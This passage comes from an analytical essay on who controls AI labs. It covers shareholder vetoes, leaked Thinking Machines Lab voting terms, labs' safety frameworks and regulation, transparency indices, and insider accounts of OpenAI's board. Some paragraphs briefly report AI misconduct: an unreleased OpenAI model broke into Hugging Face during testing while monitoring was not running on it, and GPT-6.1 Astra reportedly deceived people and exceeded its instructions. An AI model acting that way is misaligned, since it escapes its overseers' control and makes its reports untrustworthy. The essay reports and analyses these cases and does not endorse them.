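The usual defense of these agreements is freedom of contract. Hiatt's *Potential Fiduciary Implications Presented by Shareholder Agreements Post-DGCL Section 122(18)* quotes a Delaware ruling that sophisticated parties should "make their own judgments about the risk they should bear". An investor who puts a billion dollars into a lab with no product may reasonably want a say in who runs it. The two sides know what they need better than a legislature does, and a contract lets them revise the terms as the company grows. Later investors can ask to see the agreement and offer less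 if they dislike it.

That answer works well for venture funds, which have lawyers and can turn down a deal, but much less well for an engineer who accepts stock on the terms offered. It also doesn't really address Fisch's first objection, because customers, governments and others who had no part in the agreement rely on a charter too.

### Two labs with the same charter

Two hypothetical Delaware labs, Alder and Birch, have charters that are identical except for the name. Each lab has five directors with one vote apiece and one class of stock with one vote a share. Neither charter restricts stockholder agreements. But Birch has signed an unfiled agreement with an investor who owns 12% of its stock, promising not to dismiss the chief executive without the investor's written consent.

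Some companies have given shareholders a veto over hiring or dismissing the chief executive. N-able needed the consent of both its private equity investors as long as they together held 30% of its stock. The founders and other early owners of Goosehead, an insurance company, had a similar veto that would last until their combined stake fell below 10%, but they gave it up in a settlement.

At Alder, three directors can dismiss the chief executive, and holders of most of the stock can get the same result by electing a new board. At Birch, even a unanimous board would need the consent of the investor, which holds 12% of the stock. Replacing the directors wouldn't help, because the promise binds the company, whoever its directors are. An outsider with only the two charters would conclude that Birch works the same way as Alder, and might well dismiss the 12% holder as unimportant.

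The veto doesn't give the investor control of Birch. The investor can use it to keep a chief executive in office, but not to remove one or choose a successor. Birch's board can still order the chief executive to hold back a model, but it can no longer enforce the order quickly. If Alder's chief executive released a model against such an order, the directors could vote for dismissal that evening, while Birch's directors would first have to persuade the investor. Birch's chief executive therefore has a strong reason to keep the investor happy, which may give the investor some practical authority over matters that the agreement doesn't mention.

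Birch's directors might go ahead with the dismissal without the investor's consent and argue that their fiduciary duties required it. The investor could sue the company for damages or ask a court to block the dismissal. It is hard to predict who would win, and a dispute over an imminent release would probably be moot before a judge ruled.

As long as the board is content with the chief executive, the two labs will look the same from outside. A dismissal that the board announces and then withdraws would be an ambiguous hint, because staff pressure can force a reversal without any contract. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. A lawsuit would be better evidence, since the complaint would probably quote the clause. But section 122(18) lets the parties choose arbitration, which is usually confidential,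 or a court outside Delaware (the Masimo dispute went to California).

If Birch went public, its prospectus would have to describe the veto if it survived the listing. The veto might also lapse without outsiders noticing, for example if the investor sold enough stock to fall below a threshold in the agreement. Birch would probably need more money before either happened, and prospective investors would ask to see the agreement. Each new reader would make a leak more likely.

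## Leaked financing terms: the case of Thinking Machines Lab

A company seeking venture money has to show its proposed terms to firms that may not invest, so terms it would never publish can still reach reporters. In spring 2025, outsiders learned of Thinking Machines Lab's proposed voting terms from documents shown to prospective investors. The company was about seven months old and had no product.

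### The original story and its copies

In the week ending May 2, 2025, The Information published *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, by Stephanie Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas. Mira Murati had told potential investors that she was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The reporters cited "documents shared with potential investors" for terms that gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) relayed their report that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the usual votes.

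Documents like these are better evidence than an insider's recollection, because people misremember voting formulas and a company that misdescribes its terms while selling stock risks a fraud claim. But the deal had not closed, so the documents showed only what the company was proposing at the time.

Lawyers told The Information, for a follow-up article, that this level of control was unprecedented. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, an investor for 25 years, told Garfinkle that he had seen such an arrangement only once, in another deal a few weeks earlier. They were giving opinions about how unusual the clause was, not confirming the terms, and Sands had read about Murati's deal in the press. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz didn't reply.

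The wording had already become less accurate in the follow-up, which stated that Murati "essentially has full veto power" over acquisitions, the firing of executives and executive pay. "Has" was premature, and "veto" was too weak, since a director with most of the votes can also push through a decision that everyone else opposes.

Other outlets then treated the terms as settled. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* said that Murati "holds" votes that outweigh the rest of the board. CryptoRank said the same, though it credited The Information. Neither offered new evidence. Someone who found all these articles might think that several publications had independently established the fact, when all of them relied on the same documents.

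### Why the votes come in two layers

On a board of five, the other four directors would cast four votes and Murati five, or 56% of the total. On a board of *n* directors, she would cast *n* of 2*n* − 1 votes, which is always more than half, so adding directors could never let the others outvote her. A charter that simply gave her five votes would have the same effect at first, but after two more directors joined, the other directors would have six votes to her five. An outsider who obtains the clause should check whether it sets her votes by a formula or as a fixed number.

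Murati's board vote would not be secure by itself. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware corporation, as most venture-backed American companies are, stockholders with a majority of the votes could ordinarily remove her from the board, and she would lose that vote. The founding team's 100-vote shares protect against this. If the team owns a fraction *f* of all the shares and every other share carries one vote, the team has a majority when 100*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/101, about 1%.

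Ten votes a share would have been enough for most purposes. Suppose the team starts with 40% of the stock and each funding round sells 15% of the company to new investors. The team would keep a majority of the votes for nine rounds with ten votes a share, and for 22 rounds with 100. Hardly any company raises money that many times. Having 100 votes a share is more useful if members of the team sell their shares or leave, because the few who remain can still outvote everyone else.

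Founders often sign voting agreements that oblige them to support the investors' board candidates, so they can't use their shares to remove those directors. Murati's weighted board vote would let her outvote them instead.

But Murati does not necessarily control the founding team's majority. According to Garfinkle, the team included many researchers and advisers from OpenAI, and it isn't publicly known how the shares were divided among them. The investor Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines* page lists six co-founders, three of whom have since left for competitors. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). What happened to their votes could decide whether Murati can be removed. The table uses invented holdings to show how.

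| Holder | Shares | Votes if leavers keep 100 a share | Votes if leavers drop to one a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | 15 | 1,500 (36.9%) | 1,500 (58.3%) |
| Three co-founders who leave | 15 | 1,500 (36.9%) | 15 (0.6%) |
| Rest of the founding team | 10 | 1,000 (24.6%) | 1,000 (38.8%) |
| Investors and other staff | 60 | 60 (1.5%) | 60 (2.3%) |

If founding team members who left keep their special votes, the three who went to competitors have as many votes as Murati, the chief executive. Together with the rest of the founding team, they could remove her from the board, which would also end her weighted vote. If the charter converts the shares of those who leave into ordinary ones, Murati gains a voting majority without buying shares or amending anything. In both cases, the investors and other staff own 60% of the company but have almost no say.

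Startups usually make founders earn their stock over about four years and can buy back the unearned shares of anyone who leaves, so the three who left may have kept little. The founding team may also have given Murati their proxies or promised in an unfiled agreement to vote with her, which would have given her a stockholder majority from the start.

### Proposed, signed and in force

Investors and a company usually begin with a term sheet, a short, mostly nonbinding summary of the deal. The leaked documents come from this stage. The investors and the company then sign the purchase agreement and any stockholder agreements, and the company files a new charter at or just before closing. Even then, a voting right lasts only until an amendment to the charter removes it or it reaches an end date or condition written into the charter.

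Outsiders can follow the financial terms until the round closed, partly because one of the investors was the government of Albania, where Murati was born. The Albanian Council of Ministers' *Akt normativ nr. 3* (2025) amended the national budget on April 29 to invest 1 billion lek, about $10 million, in the company. In early June the finance minister, Petrit Malaj, told a parliamentary committee that Thinking Machines had secured $1.7 billion of its $2 billion target and expected a valuation of $10 billion, according to his speech in A2 CNN's *Ahead of the 2025 budget amendment, Minister Malaj presents the normative act* (2025).

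On June 23, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited unnamed people who put the sum at close to $2 billion and confirmed that Andreessen Horowitz had led the round. By late July, Fortune (2025) described a completed $2 billion seed round, and most coverage gave the valuation as $12 billion. The two valuations reflect the same price, since Bloomberg's $10 billion was the value before the investment and the $12 billion included the new $2 billion.

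The leaked documents were therefore right about the size of the round, the price and the lead investor, so they were very likely genuine. This supports the voting terms only indirectly. The Albanian act authorizes the spending without mentioning a class of stock or its votes, and Malaj's speech covers the prospects for profit at length but not the state's rights as a stockholder. About seven weeks passed between the leak and Bloomberg's report that the company had raised the money, enough time for an investor to bargain the terms down. Since Murati got the money at the price she had asked for, she probably didn't have to give up much voting power, but this is a guess.

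Nobody appears to have published the company's charter as of early December 2026, and coverage of its fundraising this year doesn't seem to have revisited the voting terms, which may well have changed. Garfinkle noted that investors in later rounds will ask for more conventional rules if a company does poorly. Nvidia bought a stake in March 2026, and a much larger round was still in preparation in November, according to Nikita Statsenko of the Russian business site rb.ru. A valuation of $40 billion would make it easier for Murati to refuse concessions, but Statsenko also reported that a third of the team had left, which would strengthen investors' bargaining position.

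So far, the evidence supports only the claim that Murati was due to receive a deciding board vote under terms proposed in spring 2025. She may well control the board, but establishing that requires evidence from the two later stages.

### The dispute over a board that can't outvote its founder

Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to provide a check on major corporate decisions. He argued that if one founder can win every vote, the other directors effectively lose their role in decisions such as when to sell the company.

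The other directors could still inspect the company's records and put their objections in the minutes, and Murati would owe the company the same fiduciary duties as they do. But directors who know they will be outvoted have less reason to study a question, much as the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model do less work when they expect a superior to step in. At an AI lab, that question might be whether a model is safe to release, and under the leaked terms Murati could release one even if all four other directors wanted to hold it back.

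She could also hold back a model that all four wanted to release. Founders who ask for this kind of power often say they need it to resist investors, and Sands made a similar argument to Garfinkle. He said investors tend to gain board seats as a company raises more money, until they can outnumber the founders and the independent directors. He called the weighted vote a "governance innovation" because it prevents this, though he thought few founders could get one.

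Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings pointed out that these provisions sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. That is true in ordinary times, but in a crisis the legal right matters, because a founder's practical authority depends on the confidence of the staff and the board and can disappear within hours. Murati saw this in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and made her interim chief executive. Under the terms in the leaked documents, the Thinking Machines board couldn't have dismissed Murati.

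Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why an investor might accept these terms. If the lab failed, a company like Microsoft would probably still pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team. Investors could expect to recover their money because they have a liquidation preference, which entitles them to be repaid from a sale before the founders receive anything. In the meantime, they would own what Butler called an option on the next Meta or Google.

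But this protection depends on someone agreeing to sell the company, which is the decision Okike was worried about. Investors can often block a sale through a separate vote of their class of stock, but they can't use that vote to force a sale on a founder who wants to carry on. Another company can also hire employees without buying the business, as OpenAI did when it hired Zoph and Metz from Thinking Machines, and investors get no money back when people leave this way.

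Murati has argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). She may have meant government or industry-wide checks. A board's power to overrule the chief executive is also a structural check, and the terms her company circulated in 2025 would have removed it.

It is unclear whether other labs have copied the arrangement. Okike expected it to stay rare because investors would refuse it, while The Information suggested in a follow-up that it might be becoming mainstream. Its evidence was the other deal Sands had seen, involving a defense AI startup that was still raising money. Sands didn't name the company, so nobody else can check its charter or find out whether the term survived.

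### Why terms leak and how to check them

Dozens of people may see a financing proposal. Venture firms rarely sign confidentiality agreements to hear a pitch, and a firm that turns the deal down has little reason to protect the company. Several funds passed on Thinking Machines because Murati's pitch contained nothing about products or financial plans, according to Maginative. One fund that passed evidently talked to the Financial Times, whose report CryptoRank relayed.

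Investors also have reasons to leak. In September 2026 The Information reported that Thinking Machines was seeking billions more. Amir Efrati, one of its journalists, wrote on X that Andreessen Horowitz was the origin of this news, because the firm had mentioned the talks to the investors in its funds. Venture firms depend on those investors for their next fund, so they like to report that a company they backed at $12 billion may soon be worth more than three times as much. A founder's side might also leak a high price to hurry hesitant investors.

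These motives affect which facts get out, though they don't make a leak false. A backer with good news has good reason to mention the valuation and little reason to mention that it accepted almost no votes. Someone who disliked the deal is more likely to bring up its terms. It isn't known who leaked the 2025 documents, which could have come from either group, or from an employee or a lawyer.

A reporter who receives such a leak should ask to see the clause, with the draft's date and version, because a summary may not show whether the number of votes is fixed or set by a formula. A second copy is useful only if it came from another recipient, because two people reading the same file count as one source. After closing, the best person to ask is an investor who signed, since one who declined to invest in April may never have seen the final documents. The reporter can also ask the company a narrow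 question, such as whether any director has more than one vote. A refusal to answer proves little, but a flat denial would be risky for the company if the charter contradicted it.

Anyone repeating the story has the easier job of rereading the original first. The Information revised its September article on the day it appeared, raising the sum to several times the original figure. According to Dina, the site Tech Funding News still based a full analysis on the old figure a day later.

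The charter would show whether most of the 2025 story is true, because the extra director votes and the 100-vote shares are valid in Delaware only if the charter includes them. The venture industry's model charter, NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, assumes that the board can't create a new series of preferred stock by itself, so stockholders must approve a charter amendment for each new series. If Thinking Machines followed the model, someone could order the versions from before and after each later round and see whether Murati's vote had changed.

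The text might still not show which terms are in force. When Zach Stein-Perlman ordered Anthropic's charters from Delaware for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he found a provision that depended on the date when the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The charter didn't show whether that had happened, so he turned to press estimates, which put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024. Murati's vote could also have a condition, for example that it lapses if she stops being chief executive or sells most of her stock. Outsiders could easily see that she had left the job, but they might need another leak to learn that she had sold the stock.

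## Safety frameworks as evidence of who decides on training and release

Charters and financing terms can establish who elects a lab's directors, but they rarely mention AI models. The most direct written evidence about decisions to train or release a model is usually a safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its models and who decides what to do in response. Most people consult these frameworks for the risk thresholds and tests, but outsiders can also read them much as they would a charter, to see who has which rights.

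Reading a framework this way means looking for four roles. The recommender reviews the test results and gives advice. The approver decides whether the model can go ahead. A veto holder, if there is one, can block or reverse an approval. The fourth role is the power to amend the framework, including who holds the other roles. A safety team that only recommends has no formal authority over a release, however much its advice counts in practice.

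### Who holds the roles in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers decision-making in an appendix. The text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the decision-making roles may change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, while the company was still private. The current xAI framework (2026) took effect on June 30.

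| Lab | Recommends | Approves | Can veto | Can amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board, which may reverse a decision | Chief executive or a designee, on the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | Board, after consulting the Trust |
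| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, Reflection AI | No known framework | No known framework | No known framework | No known framework |

At OpenAI, nearly all authority traces back to the chief executive. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Management can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is ambiguous. This could matter a great deal, because a model outside the framework does not go through the process at all.

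The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". But the framework doesn't require management to wait for the board before releasing a model, so directors who objected might have to withdraw one that customers were already using.

Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve decisions about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer's approval is a weaker check than it appears.

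The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the two have made it. Both bodies must approve it in advance only if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models already create similar risks. The policy doesn't specify who determines whether the role is major. It makes the officer responsible for judgment calls about interpretation, so one of the two people this veto is meant to check may decide whether it applies.

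Under the policy, the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Trustees reportedly took part in one model's rollout. But risk reports appear every three to six months, not with each new model, so approving a report is different from approving a particular release.

xAI's framework contains criteria but no decision-makers. The company commits to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the sentence leaves out who determines this. Its governance section consists of two sentences. They are almost word for word the same as two sentences in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document that OpenAI (2026) had published on May 28, about a month earlier. OpenAI went on to name the companies responsible and to refer readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details. xAI added nothing comparable.

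Both companies may have worked from a common template. Either way, the passage is evidence that xAI wanted to comply with the law, but outsiders can learn very little from it about how xAI makes decisions. SpaceX's voting figures are still a better guide to who could stop a Grok model, even though they concern only the election of directors.

The frameworks are also clearer about release than about training. OpenAI's appendix assigns the advisory group to review each covered deployment, while safeguards during development are mandatory only for models that reach "Critical" capability, the higher of two danger thresholds. Anthropic's officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't define "relevant". Outsiders can't learn from either document who approves an ordinary training run.

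### Labs with nothing published

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with safety policies. The twelve include xAI, Nvidia and the Korean internet company Naver, but not Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral or Reflection AI, an American startup that develops open-weight models. The list reflects policies from 2025, but none of these four appears to have published one since.

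A missing framework doesn't mean a lab lacks a procedure. Safe Superintelligence had no product when Nvidia invested, so it may never have faced a release decision. Without a framework, outsiders can fall back on the board's default authority and what they know about the board. For Thinking Machines, they mainly know the leaked terms under which Mira Murati would have outvoted all the other directors.

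### What the rules require

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and legislators later borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws the frameworks influenced. Companies that meet the size thresholds now have less choice about whether to publish a framework, but they still have considerable freedom over its content.

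| Rule | Developers covered | Governance, ownership or named responsibility | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A description of internal governance practices | The public |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Similar thresholds | A similar description, plus a statement covering ownership | The public for the framework, a state office for the ownership statement |
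| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Who oversees, manages and checks the risks | The EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| White House accord | Six companies | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Unclear |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it makes sure staff carry out its framework. It doesn't have to name the person who approves a release, and the law doesn't cover ownership. xAI's two sentences may therefore be enough to comply. Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties and don't need a framework, which probably exempts Safe Superintelligence and perhaps the other labs without one.

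California keeps some of the information it collects from large developers confidential. These developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but legislators removed that provision. As a result, the state may know about a dangerous model that a lab has decided not to release, while the public does not.

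New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act goes further than California's law on ownership, which large developers will have to cover in a disclosure statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will also have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no evidence yet.

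The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the most specific about who is responsible for what. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must assign oversight of the risks to a board committee or an independent body, and management of them to particular executives. Another executive, who doesn't run the business activities that create the risks, supports and monitors that work, and internal or external auditors check it. A sample framework on METR's website (2025) has a separate section defining these responsibilities.

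The public may never see the full frameworks, because signatories give them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as such a summary, so a fuller document exists. xAI has signed the same chapter, so the Commission may well have the names that xAI's public framework leaves out. The same could be true of Mistral, another signatory, if it has a model that meets the threshold.

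OpenAI's summary names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". This gives a European body a formal say, but a parent company can ordinarily replace its subsidiary's directors, so the board is in a poor position to overrule managers in San Francisco.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties under the AI Act. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is entirely voluntary. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. SpaceX's promise presumably covers xAI. An auditor could check whether the people named in a framework actually make the decisions, which no outsider can do from the text. The audits' usefulness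 to the public will depend on whether anyone publishes the findings. None of the four labs without a framework is among the six companies.

### Binding procedure or revisable policy?

A framework can be read as a procedure that the company has to follow. SB 53 supports this reading because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A company might worry more about having to admit a violation in public.

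OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also gives this reading some support. *Path to Astra*, which the company published on September 1, announced that the Astra model was the first to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had also made a monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, although this added roughly 20% to the computing power they needed.

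Still, the framework may not have been the reason. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and a company without a framework might have reacted the same way. Constantin also reported that the monitoring had not been running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Even if staff follow a procedure strictly, it offers no protection from a model they have judged too weak to need it.

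In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy. Tracking and disclosing such a short delay suggests that the company saw the policy as more than publicity. But it responded by extending the evaluation interval from three months to six, which also supports the view that a framework is company policy that management can revise when it becomes inconvenient.

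Larger revisions show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That version also stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace.

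That may be a good reason for the change, but the change shows that the old promise bound Anthropic only until the board approved a new one. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some have strengthened outside checks, such as version 3.2, which gave the Trust its powers over external reviews. Version 3.4, however, narrowed access to completely unredacted risk reports. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to them, and now a smaller group of at least 200 employees is.

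OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's text is narrower than this suggests, allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms the rival's action, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether most of these conditions hold.

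In the same version, OpenAI predicted that it would update the framework again before any model reached Critical capability. But it announced the rewrite only in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that threshold. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

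A company can also change how a framework works without editing it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose updates to it. If that person had lost their staff, the role would have become much weaker without any change to the text.

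Labs are most clearly bound by law to follow the documents that contain the least about decisions. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which it released in December 2025, before any other major lab had detailed such plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI likewise published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California, which covers deployment decisions mainly by referring to the appendix of its *Preparedness Framework*. It is unclear whether the reference makes the appendix enforceable.

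The compliance document also doesn't say who approves changes to it. Seven officers and groups may propose changes, the legal department runs the process, and OpenAI presents material updates to the Foundation board's safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight". SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

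An engineer or product manager who wants to ship a model has to follow the procedure in the lab's safety framework, but the chief executive and the board can change that procedure, though they usually have to give some public explanation. A framework is therefore fairly good evidence of who was supposed to decide on a given date. Outsiders should save a copy, because the next version may assign the decision to someone else.

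### What the transparency indices measure

Several groups grade labs on their safety practices or openness. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter controls on advanced AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies in six areas, including safety frameworks and governance. The panel uses published material and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower.

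The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and last-placed Mistral all received failing grades.

This ranking matches the table of roles fairly well, since labs that name their decision-makers ranked higher than those that don't. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the graders read many of the same documents. A company can also earn credit for a detailed procedure whether or not its managers follow it.

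The Institute's supporting material may be more useful than the grades. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets the text of each company's framework beside the matching measure in the EU code, so readers can find the gaps without relying on a panel's judgment. But the comparison goes out of date quickly. It used xAI's framework of August 20, 2025, which xAI (2025) replaced on December 31 and again the following June.

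The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities compile, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers had revised the indicators and made the test harder. IBM scored 95, Mistral fell from 55 to 18, and xAI scored 14.

Most of the points are for information about training data, computing power, a model's properties and its use after release. A company could score well without revealing who can stop a launch. It could also score badly for keeping its training data secret, even if it described its decision rights precisely. Outsiders therefore still have reason to read the framework itself, even with both indexes available.

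### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026) relayed in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

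OpenAI's cancelled launch showed that somebody inside the company could stop a release that was only weeks away, and that bad test results reached whoever had that power. A lab whose managers ignored its safety staff would have been unlikely to cancel the launch and publicly explain why.

It is much weaker evidence about who made the decision. Jain may have decided as the chief executive's designee. Sam Altman may have accepted the Safety Advisory Group's advice against release, or he may have wanted to cancel before anyone advised him to. The board's safety committee may have insisted on cancelling. Each of these would have led to the same announcement, and the executive who explains a decision to a newspaper may not be the one who made it. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", but he was contrasting the company with outside authorities, so the phrase doesn't show who within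 OpenAI decided.

The cancellation should only slightly change an outsider's mind about whether OpenAI's safety staff have a veto. Suppose the outsider begins by thinking it equally likely that the staff can block a release and that they can only advise against one. If they have a veto and use it, a model with these test results is certain to be cancelled. If they can only advise, and management follows such advice, say, 90% of the time, the model has a 90% chance of being cancelled. After seeing the cancellation, the outsider should put the probability of a veto at 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Even if management followed the advice only half the time, the probability would rise to only 67%.

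The commercial stakes were also lower than they might have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 was supposed to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help, but OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. Management might be less willing to follow the same advice if a competitor were ahead and the company had nothing else ready.

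If the *Preparedness Framework* governed the decision, the chief executive could have overruled Jain and the advisory group, and the board could have overruled the chief executive. The board can reverse refusals as well as approvals, so it could even have ordered the release to go ahead. But these are rights on paper, and the cancellation didn't test any of them, because no disagreement became public.

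The framework may not have governed the decision. Its tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which don't include deception. Deception can still matter indirectly, because OpenAI may rely on evidence that a dangerous model shows very little of it as one of the safeguards for that model. The framework could plausibly have applied to GPT-6.1 in this way, since the model's predecessor had Critical cyber capability. But OpenAI could equally have applied a separate quality standard, in which case the appendix wouldn't show who had the final decision.

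The announcement also covered only release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Cancelling external deployment doesn't establish that employees stopped using the model, or that anyone with the power to stop them considered doing so. Any risk assessment of this internal use would be in the confidential summaries that OpenAI is required to send to California.

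A recorded disagreement would be far more informative. If the Safety Advisory Group had advised against launching a model and the company had released it anyway, outsiders would know that the group had no effective veto. If the board had blocked a model that the chief executive had approved, outsiders would know that the board's power had worked at least once. Companies seldom announce such disputes, so the evidence would probably have to come from someone who was there.

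## Insider accounts and press investigations

Testimony is a person's account of a decision they took part in, watched or heard about from someone who did. They may give it to a reporter, in a book, on a podcast or under oath. It is often the only evidence of how people behaved. A leaked document is a record made for another purpose, usually before outsiders were asking about its subject.

A board's official minutes can conflict with other records of the same decision. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Sam Altman for The New Yorker in 2026, found notes from the time showing that Karnofsky voted against it. The official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI told the reporters that several employees remember one. Anyone who had only the minutes would think that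 no director had voted against the plan.

### What only a witness can tell

Some governance arrangements are never written down. Around the time he became OpenAI's chief executive, Altman agreed to resign if two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, both thought it necessary. Brockman calls the pact informal and Altman disputes how others describe it, but all three confirmed to Farrow and Marantz that it existed. Their agreement on this point is good evidence because Sutskever later voted to dismiss Altman. The board had not known about the pact, and it would not have appeared in any charter or stockholder agreement.

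Witnesses can also describe whom a decision-maker consulted, who gave way and whose objections had no effect. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A month later, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. The board had formal authority over both releases but, if these accounts are right, knew too little to use that authority in time.

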